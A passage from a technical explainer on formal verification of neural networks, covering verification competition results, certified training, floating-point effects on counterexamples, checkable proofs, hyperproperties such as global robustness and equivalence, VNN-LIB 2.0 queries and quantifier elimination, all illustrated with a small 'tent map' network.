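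The number of inputs matters because verifiers can split a low-dimensional input region directly. The TLLVerifyBench networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs. Four branch-and-bound or set-based tools solved all 32 problems, even though each input ranges from −2 to 2. Problems with few inputs can still be hard. LSNC-ReLU has only six inputs, and on the similar lsnc benchmark, α,β-CROWN had to examine 142 million cases before its developers added clipping.

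Queries tend to take longest when the input region is medium-sized, where the property still holds but many neurons are unstable. A tiny region leaves most neurons stable, and a large one often contains a counterexample that an attack can find quickly. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, even though its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs. The traffic-sign benchmark allows far larger changes, and no tool proved any of its 45 properties in 2025 or 2026. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them in 2025 and to 36 in 2026.

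The number of unstable neurons can change even when the function does not. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. The tent map can illustrate the idea. Its first neuron always outputs x on the range from 0 to 1, and

x = ReLU(x − 1/4) − ReLU(1/4 − x) + 1/4.

Both new neurons switch phase at x = 1/4, so replacing the old neuron with them raises the number of unstable neurons from one to three. The number of possible phase combinations rises from two to eight, although only three of the eight occur for more than one input.

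The relaxation also becomes looser. The triangle for the first new neuron allows outputs up to 3x/4. At x = 1/2, the true output is 1/4, but the triangle allows 3/8. The network multiplies this output by 2, so the upper bound on y rises from 1 to 1.25. A verifier that previously needed no split to prove that y never exceeds 1 now needs one. Splitting at x = 1/4 makes both new neurons stable in each half and returns the bound to 1.

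ReluSplitter's 2026 benchmark mixes original and altered problems based on ACAS Xu and three sets of image networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems, PyRAT solved 78 per cent and NNV 48 per cent. The benchmark is clear evidence that difficulty depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself. A developer could therefore simplify a network before verifying it to make the problem easier.

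The type of activation function also affects how much computation a solver needs. A transformer multiplies input-dependent quantities together and applies softmax, which contains exponentials, so its verifier must enclose more complicated surfaces than the ReLU's two lines. On the power-grid benchmark, which involves sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems, PyRAT solved 40 and NNV solved 19. The traffic-sign networks use an activation that jumps between −1 and 1, so the size of the input region may not be the only reason for the lack of proofs.

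The effect of depth is harder to measure because deeper networks usually differ in other ways too. MetaRoom includes four-layer and six-layer networks, and the CIFAR-100 networks have 19 and 21 layers, but the overall solve rates combine the different depths. The main evidence for the effect of depth is therefore the mechanism described earlier, in which loose bounds in one layer make more neurons unstable in the next.

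### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a box around each training image, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst outputs within those bounds give the right class.

The simplest version uses plain intervals, which give loose bounds for the tent map because they do not account for how its two neurons cancel each other out. Training with intervals penalises this kind of cancellation and favours networks on which simple bounds are tight. This makes verification easier but restricts the functions the network can learn in practice, which tends to reduce accuracy.

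For a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with training on attacks. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

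| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

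Training the standard CIFAR-10 network for guarantees at a radius of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. Verification was easier at the larger radius, with about a fifth as many timeouts, presumably because training for that radius relied more heavily on simple bounds.

Verification timeouts can also distort research, as the two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 show. The standard network had the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one had more than twice as many timeouts. If every property that timed out were true, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62 per cent, so the results do not establish which network is more robust.

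Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time in total without giving an answer. Kaulen selected 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition, including 18 that had timed out in his own runs. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck solved 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of them, but no proofs.

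### Verifying a network in parts

Compositional verification divides a network into parts and verifies each separately. The first proof establishes a condition on the values that pass from one part to the next. The second assumes this condition and derives the property of the final output. If the condition is well chosen, the verifier never has to consider combinations of phases across the whole network.

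The tent map can be divided between its hidden neurons and its output. Suppose the first proof establishes that b ≥ 0 and b ≥ a − 1/2, where a and b are the outputs of the two hidden neurons. The second part computes y = 2a − 4b. Doubling both inequalities and adding them gives 4b ≥ 2a − 1, so y ≤ 1. This second proof doesn't need to refer to x or to any phase.

If the first proof established only the separate ranges of a and b, the second could show only that y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the property. The main difficulty is therefore finding a condition that is simple enough to prove but keeps the relationships the property depends on. In an image network, thousands of values may pass from one part to the next, so people cannot write this condition by hand.

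NeuralSAT's developers Hai Duong, David Shriver, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer applied this approach, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, to neural networks in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). The approach could matter most for networks too large for a verifier to process at once, but it still requires tight bounds within each part.

### The distance to language models

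The competition benchmark closest to language-model safety is safeNLP, whose classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters and work on embeddings from a separate language model. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each. They proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, more than 60 per cent, even though the developers had trained the networks against attacks on these same regions.

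The vision transformers are closer in architecture to a language model, but they had to be simplified considerably. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use a simpler form of normalisation than standard transformers do. Even with these changes, α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5 per cent of the problems.

Deployed language models have billions of parameters or more. The VGG16 results show that size alone does not rule out verification, but language models combine several features that increase the computation it needs. They have many layers, each with softmax and products of variables, and their inputs contain thousands of numbers for every word or word fragment. They also generate text by running repeatedly on their own output, so a property of a whole answer involves many runs.

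Researchers have begun to work on larger transformers. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Thanh Le and Nguyen, 2026) aims to develop an abstract domain, a way of representing sets of values, for large GPT models. But even a faster verifier would need the property it checks to be written as a formula. A solver might one day prove that small changes to the numbers representing a prompt cannot change a model's next word. That would be far from proving that the model never gives dangerous advice, because nobody has defined dangerous advice in a formula.

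### Wrong answers

The competition counts both invalid counterexamples and false proofs as wrong answers. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers in 2026, which its developer attributes mainly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, 86 of them on safeNLP. It solved 89 per cent of the safeNLP problems, but the penalties reduced its score there to 0. Without the penalties, it would have narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place.

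SoundnessBench tests whether solvers produce false proofs, using networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the benchmark's 60 problems, proved 14 properties, and got the remaining problem wrong. That error, its only one in the regular track, kept it from placing first on this benchmark. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the same problems, while Vibecheck gave none but left seven unsolved.

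False proofs are harder to detect on most other benchmarks. For the vision transformers, ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, which did far better overall, proved only 123 of the same properties. The proposers had used a strong attack to remove images with counterexamples, and no tool found a counterexample in the remaining problems, so a program that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have received the same perfect score as ACT. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the competition results don't show whether its extra proofs come from that or from a bug. ACT's ten wrong answers on other benchmarks are a reason for caution.

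In a similar case from the 2025 results, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 19 problems, yet one scoring rule gave both full credit for these answers.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

These contradictions arose from how computers round numbers. A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has too few digits to store 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors and GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

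Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on the machine that checked the answers. They therefore published two sets of results, one with only counterexamples that exactly violated the property on the checking machine, and one with an allowed error of one millionth.

| Tool (2025, regular track) | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
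|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance increased the number of wrong answers because it made more counterexamples valid, and these refuted other tools' claimed proofs. Without the tolerance, SobolBox, which relies on sampling, received credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080 properties, so at most 433 could be true. With the tolerance, SobolBox kept 413 proofs and had 403 wrong answers. NNV's CIFAR-100 score fell from 100 to 0.

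A tolerance can make a solver report a true property as false. For example, the tent map's output always stays below 1.00005, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the solver would count the input 1/2 as a counterexample because its output of 1 is within 0.0001 of the forbidden range.

The 2026 rules are a compromise. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and can refute another tool's proof. If the output is only within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool gets full points, but its answer cannot refute a proof. A tool that reported the input 1/2 in the tent map example would therefore earn 10 points despite being wrong, and a tool that correctly proved the property would also earn 10. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule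 makes verdicts on borderline cases reproducible but does not determine which verdict is right.

Rounding can also affect a proof in two ways. First, rounding in the verifier's own calculations may make a bound slightly too tight, which the verifier can prevent by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say that its calculations are sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. Second, the deployed network also rounds, so a proof about exact real numbers does not cover its outputs unless the proof leaves a margin larger than the rounding error. Someone who needs the output to stay below 1 on a real machine should therefore prove a slightly lower limit and separately bound the machine's rounding error.

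### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could support an "unsatisfiable" answer by writing out a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can consist of a list of the cases the verifier considered and, for each case, multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction.

For the tent map and the query y > 1, the proof lists the second neuron's two phases and a multiplier of 2 for each. In the explanation of β-CROWN, setting β to 2 gave y ≤ 1 in both phases. The checker repeats that calculation and confirms that the two phases cover every input.

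A verifier that uses β-CROWN therefore already computes much of what a proof needs. The multipliers may contain rounding errors, but the checker can use exact fractions to test whether they still lead to a contradiction. The user then has to trust only the checker and its reading of the network and the query, not the thousands of lines of code that found the proof. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because an AI system wrote most of its code.

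The main drawback is the size of the proof, since every case needs its own multipliers. If each of the 1.5 billion cases in the longest quadrotor proof needed a hundred eight-byte numbers, the proof would take up 1.2 terabytes. A larger network would need more numbers per case, because the proof must also justify the bounds on the network's hidden neurons.

Elboher and colleagues split the task into two smaller proofs, one that the property holds for a simplified network and one that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. Competition entrants do not yet have to supply proofs, but the organisers describe requiring them for "unsatisfiable" answers as a longer-term goal.

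## Properties that compare several runs or several networks

Some properties constrain how a network's outputs relate to each other, and no single run can violate them. The table defines four of them.

| Property | What it compares | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Inputs x and x′, where one chosen number is larger in x′ and the rest are equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs within ε of each other | Same class |
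| Individual fairness | Two people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are within ε of each other in everything else | Same class |
| Equivalence | Two networks, f and g, on the same input | Outputs within ε of each other, or same class |

A lender might want monotonicity, so that a higher income never lowers a credit score. The fairness property covers only the attributes it names, so a network can satisfy it and still disadvantage a group through a correlated input such as a postcode. Equivalence matters to developers who prune a network (remove connections to make it smaller). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) points out that equivalence is comparatively easy to formalise. The old network serves as the specification, so nobody has to formally define what it means for an image to contain a cat.

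Computer scientists call properties of several runs hyperproperties. If a pair of runs is enough to refute one, it is a 2-safety property.

### Two copies in one query

The standard way to verify a 2-safety property is self-composition, which places two copies of a network side by side. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines the combined network as a function from (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). A solver can treat this as one larger network, and a comparison such as x < x′ as a linear inequality on its inputs.

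A counterexample to the property "a larger input gives a larger output" is a pair of inputs x < x′ whose outputs y and y′ satisfy y ≥ y′. For the tent map, the inputs 1/2 and 1 give the outputs 1 and 0, so the property is false.

The property "the output changes at most twice as fast as the input" means that |y′ − y| ≤ 2|x′ − x| for every pair of inputs. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz bound. We can assume x ≤ x′, because swapping the copies covers the remaining pairs. A counterexample must then satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 1 and

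either y′ − y > 2(x′ − x) or y − y′ > 2(x′ − x).

Only the second neuron is unstable, but it now occurs in both copies, which gives four cases:

| Neuron in the copy for x | Neuron in the copy for x′ | y′ − y |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 2(x′ − x) |
| Active | Active | −2(x′ − x) |
| Inactive | Active | 2 − 2x − 2x′ |
| Active | Inactive | 0, because x = x′ = 1/2 |

When the phases match, the outputs differ by exactly 2(x′ − x), which the property allows. If only the copy for x′ is active, then x ≤ 1/2 ≤ x′. Here y′ − y > 2(x′ − x) would require x′ < 1/2, and y − y′ > 2(x′ − x) would require x > 1/2, so neither is possible. If only the copy for x is active, the outputs are equal. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

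Self-composition leaves the problem in the same complexity class, since the phases of both copies still form a short certificate. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding an input to which two ReLU networks assign different classes is NP-complete, like the ordinary query. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the verifiers of 2017 could not check global robustness in practice, but this has since become feasible, perhaps because trained networks use far fewer phase combinations than are possible.

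### Global robustness and the decision boundary

No classifier that assigns more than one class on an unbroken range of inputs can satisfy the obvious definition of global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. A path within the range between two inputs of different classes can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The class must change across at least one step, and the two ends of that step form a counterexample.

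Suppose the tent map again labels an output of at least 1/2 as "high" and anything lower as "low". The inputs 0.249 and 0.251 have outputs 0.498 and 0.502, so they get different labels. With a smaller ε, there is still such a pair closer to the decision boundary at 1/4. Local robustness avoids this problem because its centre x̂ is fixed and can lie well away from any boundary.

Athavale and colleagues (2024) repair the definition by adding a confidence threshold τ. Many classifiers use softmax to turn their scores into probabilities, and the largest of these is the network's confidence. The repaired property requires that if the confidence at x exceeds τ, every input within ε of x gets the same class as x. Inputs near a boundary usually have low confidence, so the property no longer covers them.

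Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider even the 2024 definition too strict. Suppose a network is 95 per cent confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60 per cent confident in "cat". That violates the 2024 definition, but if the user rejects every answer below 80 per cent, nobody will act on the wrong label. Their symmetric definition therefore forbids a change of class only when the confidence exceeds τ at *both* inputs.

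The tent map shows how much this can matter. We call its output confident when it is above 3/4 or below 1/4. As just proved, the output changes at most twice as fast as the input, so a confident output can cross 1/2 only if the input moves by more than 1/8. The 2024 property therefore holds for ε up to 1/8. The output can go from a confident "high" to a confident "low" only if the input moves by more than 1/4, so the symmetric property holds for ε up to 1/4, twice as large.

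Linear queries cannot express softmax because it contains exponentials. But a confidence above τ implies that the winning score exceeds each of the others by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or about 2.2 for τ = 0.9, and the solver can test for this gap. Some less confident outputs also pass the test. With five classes, for example, a lead of 2.2 over each of the other four corresponds to a confidence of only about 69 per cent. As with any relaxation, a proof is still valid, but the verifier must check whether the confidence in each counterexample actually exceeds τ.

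Both definitions depend on the network's own confidence. A network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies them trivially, and a network that is confidently wrong about an entire region can also satisfy them.

### Queries with several networks

VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot declare a second copy of a network. One workaround is to merge several networks and part of the specification into a single ONNX file. *CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* reports that the CAISAR platform automated this merging. But *VNN-LIB 2.0* notes that a solver given the merged file cannot share bounds between the copies.

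The new version of the language addresses this. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it in December 2025, and the paper on its formal foundations followed in May 2026. After a line with the version number, the monotonicity query for the tent map could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
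  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= V[0] 1.0)))
(assert (< X[0] V[0]))
(assert (>= Y[0] W[0]))
```

Each input and output is a list of one number, and X[0] is the first element of X. The line `(equal-to f)` means that g uses the same model file as f. For the Lipschitz bound, only the last two lines change:

```
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (or (> (- W[0] Y[0]) (* 2.0 (- V[0] X[0])))
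            (> (- Y[0] W[0]) (* 2.0 (- V[0] X[0])))))
```

The declaration `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. With either declaration, the solver may be able to reuse bounds from one network for the other.

A query can also use `declare-hidden` to name values inside a network. For the tent map, such a query could restrict the search to inputs where the second neuron outputs 0.

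Every variable has a numeric type. It can be the format the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point, or `real`, which lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. A result obtained with `real` may not hold on an actual machine because of rounding. Assertions cannot mix types, so a query that compares 32-bit outputs with 8-bit ones must declare all its variables as `real`.

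The foundations paper also defines which mathematical problem each query represents. This definition is written entirely in Agda, which checks that its parts fit together. The definition depends on what the network file means, but ONNX still has no formal semantics. *VNN-LIB 2.0* therefore specifies what any network format must provide and leaves the details to be filled in for each version of ONNX.

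The assertions remain quantifier-free. A query means "there exist values for all the declared inputs that satisfy every assertion", however many networks it declares. It can therefore refute a claim about all pairs of inputs but cannot express "for every x there is some x′".

Solver support for VNN-LIB 2.0 is still uneven. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track had a version in this format, and some in the extended track were available only in it. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of these files and fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support. The organisers plan to use only the new version next year.

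A solver can follow the new format's standard and still accept only queries about one network. It can declare this limit through a standard command, `supports`. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered solver, runs that command and records the output, so users can search for solvers with the features they need.

### What independent copies lose

If a network has u unstable neurons, two copies have 2u, and the number of phase combinations rises from 2^u to 4^u. For ten unstable neurons, it rises from about a thousand to about a million. A global property covers a large input region, so u is large even for a single copy. Input splitting also takes more computation, because the combined network has twice as many inputs.

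Relaxation also loosens the bound on the difference between the two outputs. At x = 1/2, the tent map's second neuron outputs 0, but its triangle allows anything from 0 to 1/4. With two copies, the relaxed value can be 0 in one and 1/4 in the other, so the outputs can be 1 and 0 even when the inputs are the same. The bound on the difference is then 1, which already follows from the separate output ranges. Requiring x and x′ to be within 0.1 of each other does not improve it.

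Relational methods bound the difference between the copies directly. Let Δ = x′ − x, and assume that Δ is not negative. When a ReLU's input rises by Δ, its output rises by at least 0 and at most Δ. The first neuron is always active, so its output rises by exactly Δ. If the second neuron's output rises by r, then

y′ − y = 2Δ − 4r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ Δ,

which lies between −2Δ and 2Δ. This proves the Lipschitz bound without splitting any neuron, whereas the earlier proof needed four cases.

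### Comparing an old network with a new one

Teuber and colleagues' tool VeryDiff uses this idea to prove equivalence. It passes one zonotope through each network and a third for the difference between them. For a layer with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and inputs z₁ and z₂, it uses the identity

W₁z₁ − W₂z₂ = W₁(z₁ − z₂) + (W₁ − W₂)z₂.

A difference in the biases is added. If the networks have similar weights and their values have stayed close up to this layer, both terms on the right are small.

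Suppose retraining changes the tent map's weight −4 to −3.9. Both networks have the same hidden layer, so their hidden neurons produce the same values for any given input. The output layers differ only in the second neuron's weight, by 0.1, and that neuron's output b is at most 1/2, so the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.05. Computing each network's output range separately gives 0 to 1 for both, which only shows that the outputs differ by at most 1.

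VeryDiff was faster than the other tools in all nine comparisons on numerical equivalence, with median speedups above 10 in eight of them and 4.5 in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, the median speedup over α,β-CROWN exceeded 300. For networks with similar weights, the case VeryDiff was built for, these results are strong evidence against some researchers' earlier claim that general-purpose verifiers could handle equivalence well enough by combining the two networks into one.

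Tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. The decision boundary is again the problem. In the retraining example, the upper boundary moves from 0.75 to about 0.763. At x = 0.76, the old network outputs 0.48 and the new one 0.506, so they choose different classes even though their outputs differ by only 0.026. Teuber and colleagues therefore used a confidence threshold for equivalence too. With it, VeryDiff proved more than four times as many properties as α,β-CROWN.

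### Comparing nearby inputs

In an equivalence query, both networks receive the same input, so the difference between the two runs starts at 0. For global robustness, the two inputs can differ by up to ε. The verifier has to cover every such pair without treating the inputs as independent.

Athavale and colleagues solve this in their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, by giving the inputs one large shared part and two small separate ones. For inputs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, they write

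x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05e₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05e₂,

where e, e₁ and e₂ each vary from −1 to 1. Both inputs then stay between 0 and 1, and their difference, 0.05(e₁ − e₂), stays between −0.1 and 0.1. They proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that this form covers exactly the allowed pairs.

TwoSafe splits the range of e rather than the range of each input. This produces one piece with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1, and every allowed pair lies within at least one of them. If a verifier cut the range at 1/2 for both inputs, it would miss pairs that straddle the cut, such as 0.49 and 0.51.

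Athavale and colleagues tested the tool with a limit of two hours per query. LHC is a particle classifier from CERN, and HAR uses 561 sensor readings to recognise activities such as walking.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | τ | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved in 58 s |
| LHC | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved in 0.7 s | Proved in 38 s |
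| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 146 s |
| HAR | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |
| HAR | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved in 11 s |

The 2024 tool, which runs Marabou on two copies, proved none of these properties. It timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. It succeeded only on a network with seven hidden neurons that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam.

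TwoSafe's results have limits. An ε of 0.001 is a very small change, and the ACAS Xu proofs cover only narrow ranges for three of the five inputs. The HAR network was quick to verify despite its size, probably in part because its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

### One change applied to several inputs

Some attacks search for a single change that causes a network to make errors on many inputs, such as a sticker that works on any road sign. Suppose the same shift δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, applies to the tent map inputs 0.3 and 0.7, which the map classifies as high. A shift of −0.1 turns 0.3 into 0.2, and a shift of 0.1 turns 0.7 into 0.8, both of which the map classifies as low. Neither input is therefore robust on its own, but no single shift changes both labels.

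To prove this, we can subtract 1/2 from each output, so that a negative result means "low". The results are 0.1 + 2δ and 0.1 − 2δ. Their average is 0.1 whatever δ is, so they cannot both be negative. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) generalises this argument. Its method computes a linear bound for each run, combines the bounds with adjustable weights (both 1/2 here), and optimises the weights. The property is proved if the combined bound is at least zero for every allowed δ.

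### Circuits with a certificate

Comparing two networks can also test an explanation of how a network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for that behaviour. To test a candidate circuit, they fix everything outside it at constant values, often 0, and check whether the output stays about the same, usually on a sample of inputs.

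A circuit can agree with the full network on a sample of inputs but differ from it elsewhere. If we remove the tent map's second neuron, the remaining circuit computes 2x. At x = 0.45, both the circuit and the full network output 0.9. At x = 0.55, the circuit outputs 1.1 and the network outputs 0.9. The circuit is an exact explanation of the network for inputs up to 1/2, but its error grows as x increases beyond that.

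In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit agrees with the full network instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. They give both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to search a box of inputs for a point where the outputs differ by more than a tolerance. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and check its components one by one, removing each if the verifier can prove that the rest still agrees with the original.

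They compared this with the same procedure based on sampled inputs, on 100 batches of images for each of four networks. A component is a neuron in the digit network and a convolutional filter in the others.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
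| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Road signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Airport taxiways | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the certified circuits agree throughout the region because the procedure removes nothing without a proof. The sampled circuits often failed, even though they were only slightly smaller. Sampling took less than half a second per circuit on average.

Fixing the removed components at 0 is questionable, because they might never all be 0 in a real run. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits for every combination of values that the removed components can take when the input is in a given region. This query needs two separate inputs, one for the circuit and one to generate those values. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by fixing components at 0 or at their average passed this stricter test, depending on the network and the method.

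A certified circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. In the earlier example h = p − q − x, the three terms always add up to 0. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that tries one removal at a time would keep all three, although removing them together changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search leaves no such removable group if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They also identify conditions, combining both kinds of certificate, that guarantee this property.

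The method works only on networks small enough for the verifier to handle, and the experiments used small image networks. Hadad and colleagues used a general-purpose verifier. Tracking the difference between the circuit and the full network might shorten these proofs, because the two share weights.

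## Properties that alternate "for all" and "there exists"

In a query with two copies of a network, the solver chooses both inputs. Some properties instead require choosing one value in response to another. For example, a vehicle is controllable if every state has a safe action, which may differ from state to state. Logicians call "for all" and "there exists" quantifiers, and a property alternates if it has one kind within the scope of the other.

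| Property | Quantifiers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every state has a safe action | For all states, there exists an action | A state in which every action is unsafe |
| Some setting of a controller is safe for every input | There exists a setting, for all inputs | For each setting, an input that makes it unsafe |
| Every number from 0 to 1 is an output | For all y, there exists an x | A number that no input produces |

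Changing the order of the quantifiers can change whether a property holds. Suppose the tent map's input x is a state, and a controller can shift it by an action a between −1/4 and 1/4. The result is safe if f(x + a) is at least 1/2, which means that x + a lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every state from 0 to 1 has a safe action, because a shift of 1/4 works in the lower half and a shift of −1/4 works in the upper half. But no single action is safe in every state, because state 0 needs a shift of at least 1/4 and state 1 needs a shift of −1/4 or less.

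### Why one query is not enough

A property with only "for all" can be written as a query by negating it, because the negation has only "there exists". A property with only "there exists", such as "some input gives an output of at least 3/4", is already a query, and in this case "satisfiable" means the property is true.

Neither approach works for "every y from 0 to 1 is the output for some x". Refuting it requires a y for which f(x) ≠ y holds for *all* x. For the query 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) ≠ y, the solver can return y = 1 and x = 0. This shows only that the input 0 does not produce the output 1, and the property still holds for y = 1 because the input 1/2 produces it.

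The Vehicle manual gives this property, `forall y . exists x . f x == y`, as an example of what the tool rejects. Vehicle accepts a "for all" statement and a "there exists" statement joined by "and", because it can verify the two separately. Its type checker also detects alternation hidden by a negation. For example, "for every y, it is false that every x has f(x) ≠ y" contains only "for all", but it is equivalent to the rejected property.

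Some alternating properties reduce to ordinary queries. If there are finitely many actions, "there exists an action" is an "or" over those actions. Suppose the controller can shift x only by 1/4 or −1/4. A counterexample is then a state where both f(x + 1/4) and f(x − 1/4) are below 1/2. The first condition requires x > 1/2 and the second requires x < 1/2, so the query is unsatisfiable and every state has a safe action. The query needs one copy of the network per action, so two in this example.

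Continuity can also remove a quantifier. The tent map has no jumps, so if it outputs both 0 and 1, it outputs everything in between. So two ordinary queries, one for an output of at most 0 and one for an output of at least 1, prove that every number from 0 to 1 is an output. This works for any ReLU network with one output and a box of inputs. It fails with two outputs, because a network can output all four corners of a square without outputting its centre.

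### Eliminating a quantifier

Even when no such shortcut exists, an algorithm can decide every alternating property that uses only linear arithmetic and a fixed number of copies of a ReLU network with rational weights. The reason is that such a network has an exact definition in linear real arithmetic. For inputs from 0 to 1, the statement y = f(x) for the tent map means

(x ≤ 1/2 and y = 2x) or (x ≥ 1/2 and y = 2 − 2x).

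For a larger network, the formula has an extra variable for each neuron. These variables add no alternation, because the input determines their values. "Some neuron values consistent with x give the output y" is equivalent to "all neuron values consistent with x give the output y", so the extra variables can take the same quantifier as the variables next to them.

Quantifier elimination replaces "there exists an x such that ..." with an equivalent condition that doesn't mention x. The algorithm starts with the innermost quantifier and works outwards, treating "for all" as "there does not exist an exception". The final result has no variables and contains only comparisons between numbers.

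*A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* (Ferrante and Rackoff, 1975) eliminates x by testing a finite list of values. The procedure first solves every equation and inequality for x, so that each one compares x with a term that does not contain x. These terms divide the number line into points and gaps. Moving x within a gap changes none of the comparisons, so one test value per gap is enough. The order of the terms may depend on other variables, so the procedure tests every term, the average of every two terms, a value below all the terms, and a value above them all.

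For "there exists an x from 0 to 1 with f(x) = y", the formula compares x with five terms: 0, 1/2, 1, y/2 and 1 − y/2. This gives five terms, ten averages and two extreme values, or 17 tests in total. Two of them settle the matter:

- If x = y/2, then y = 2x holds automatically. The conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 become 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.
- If x = 1 − y/2, then y = 2 − 2x holds automatically. The conditions 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 also become 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

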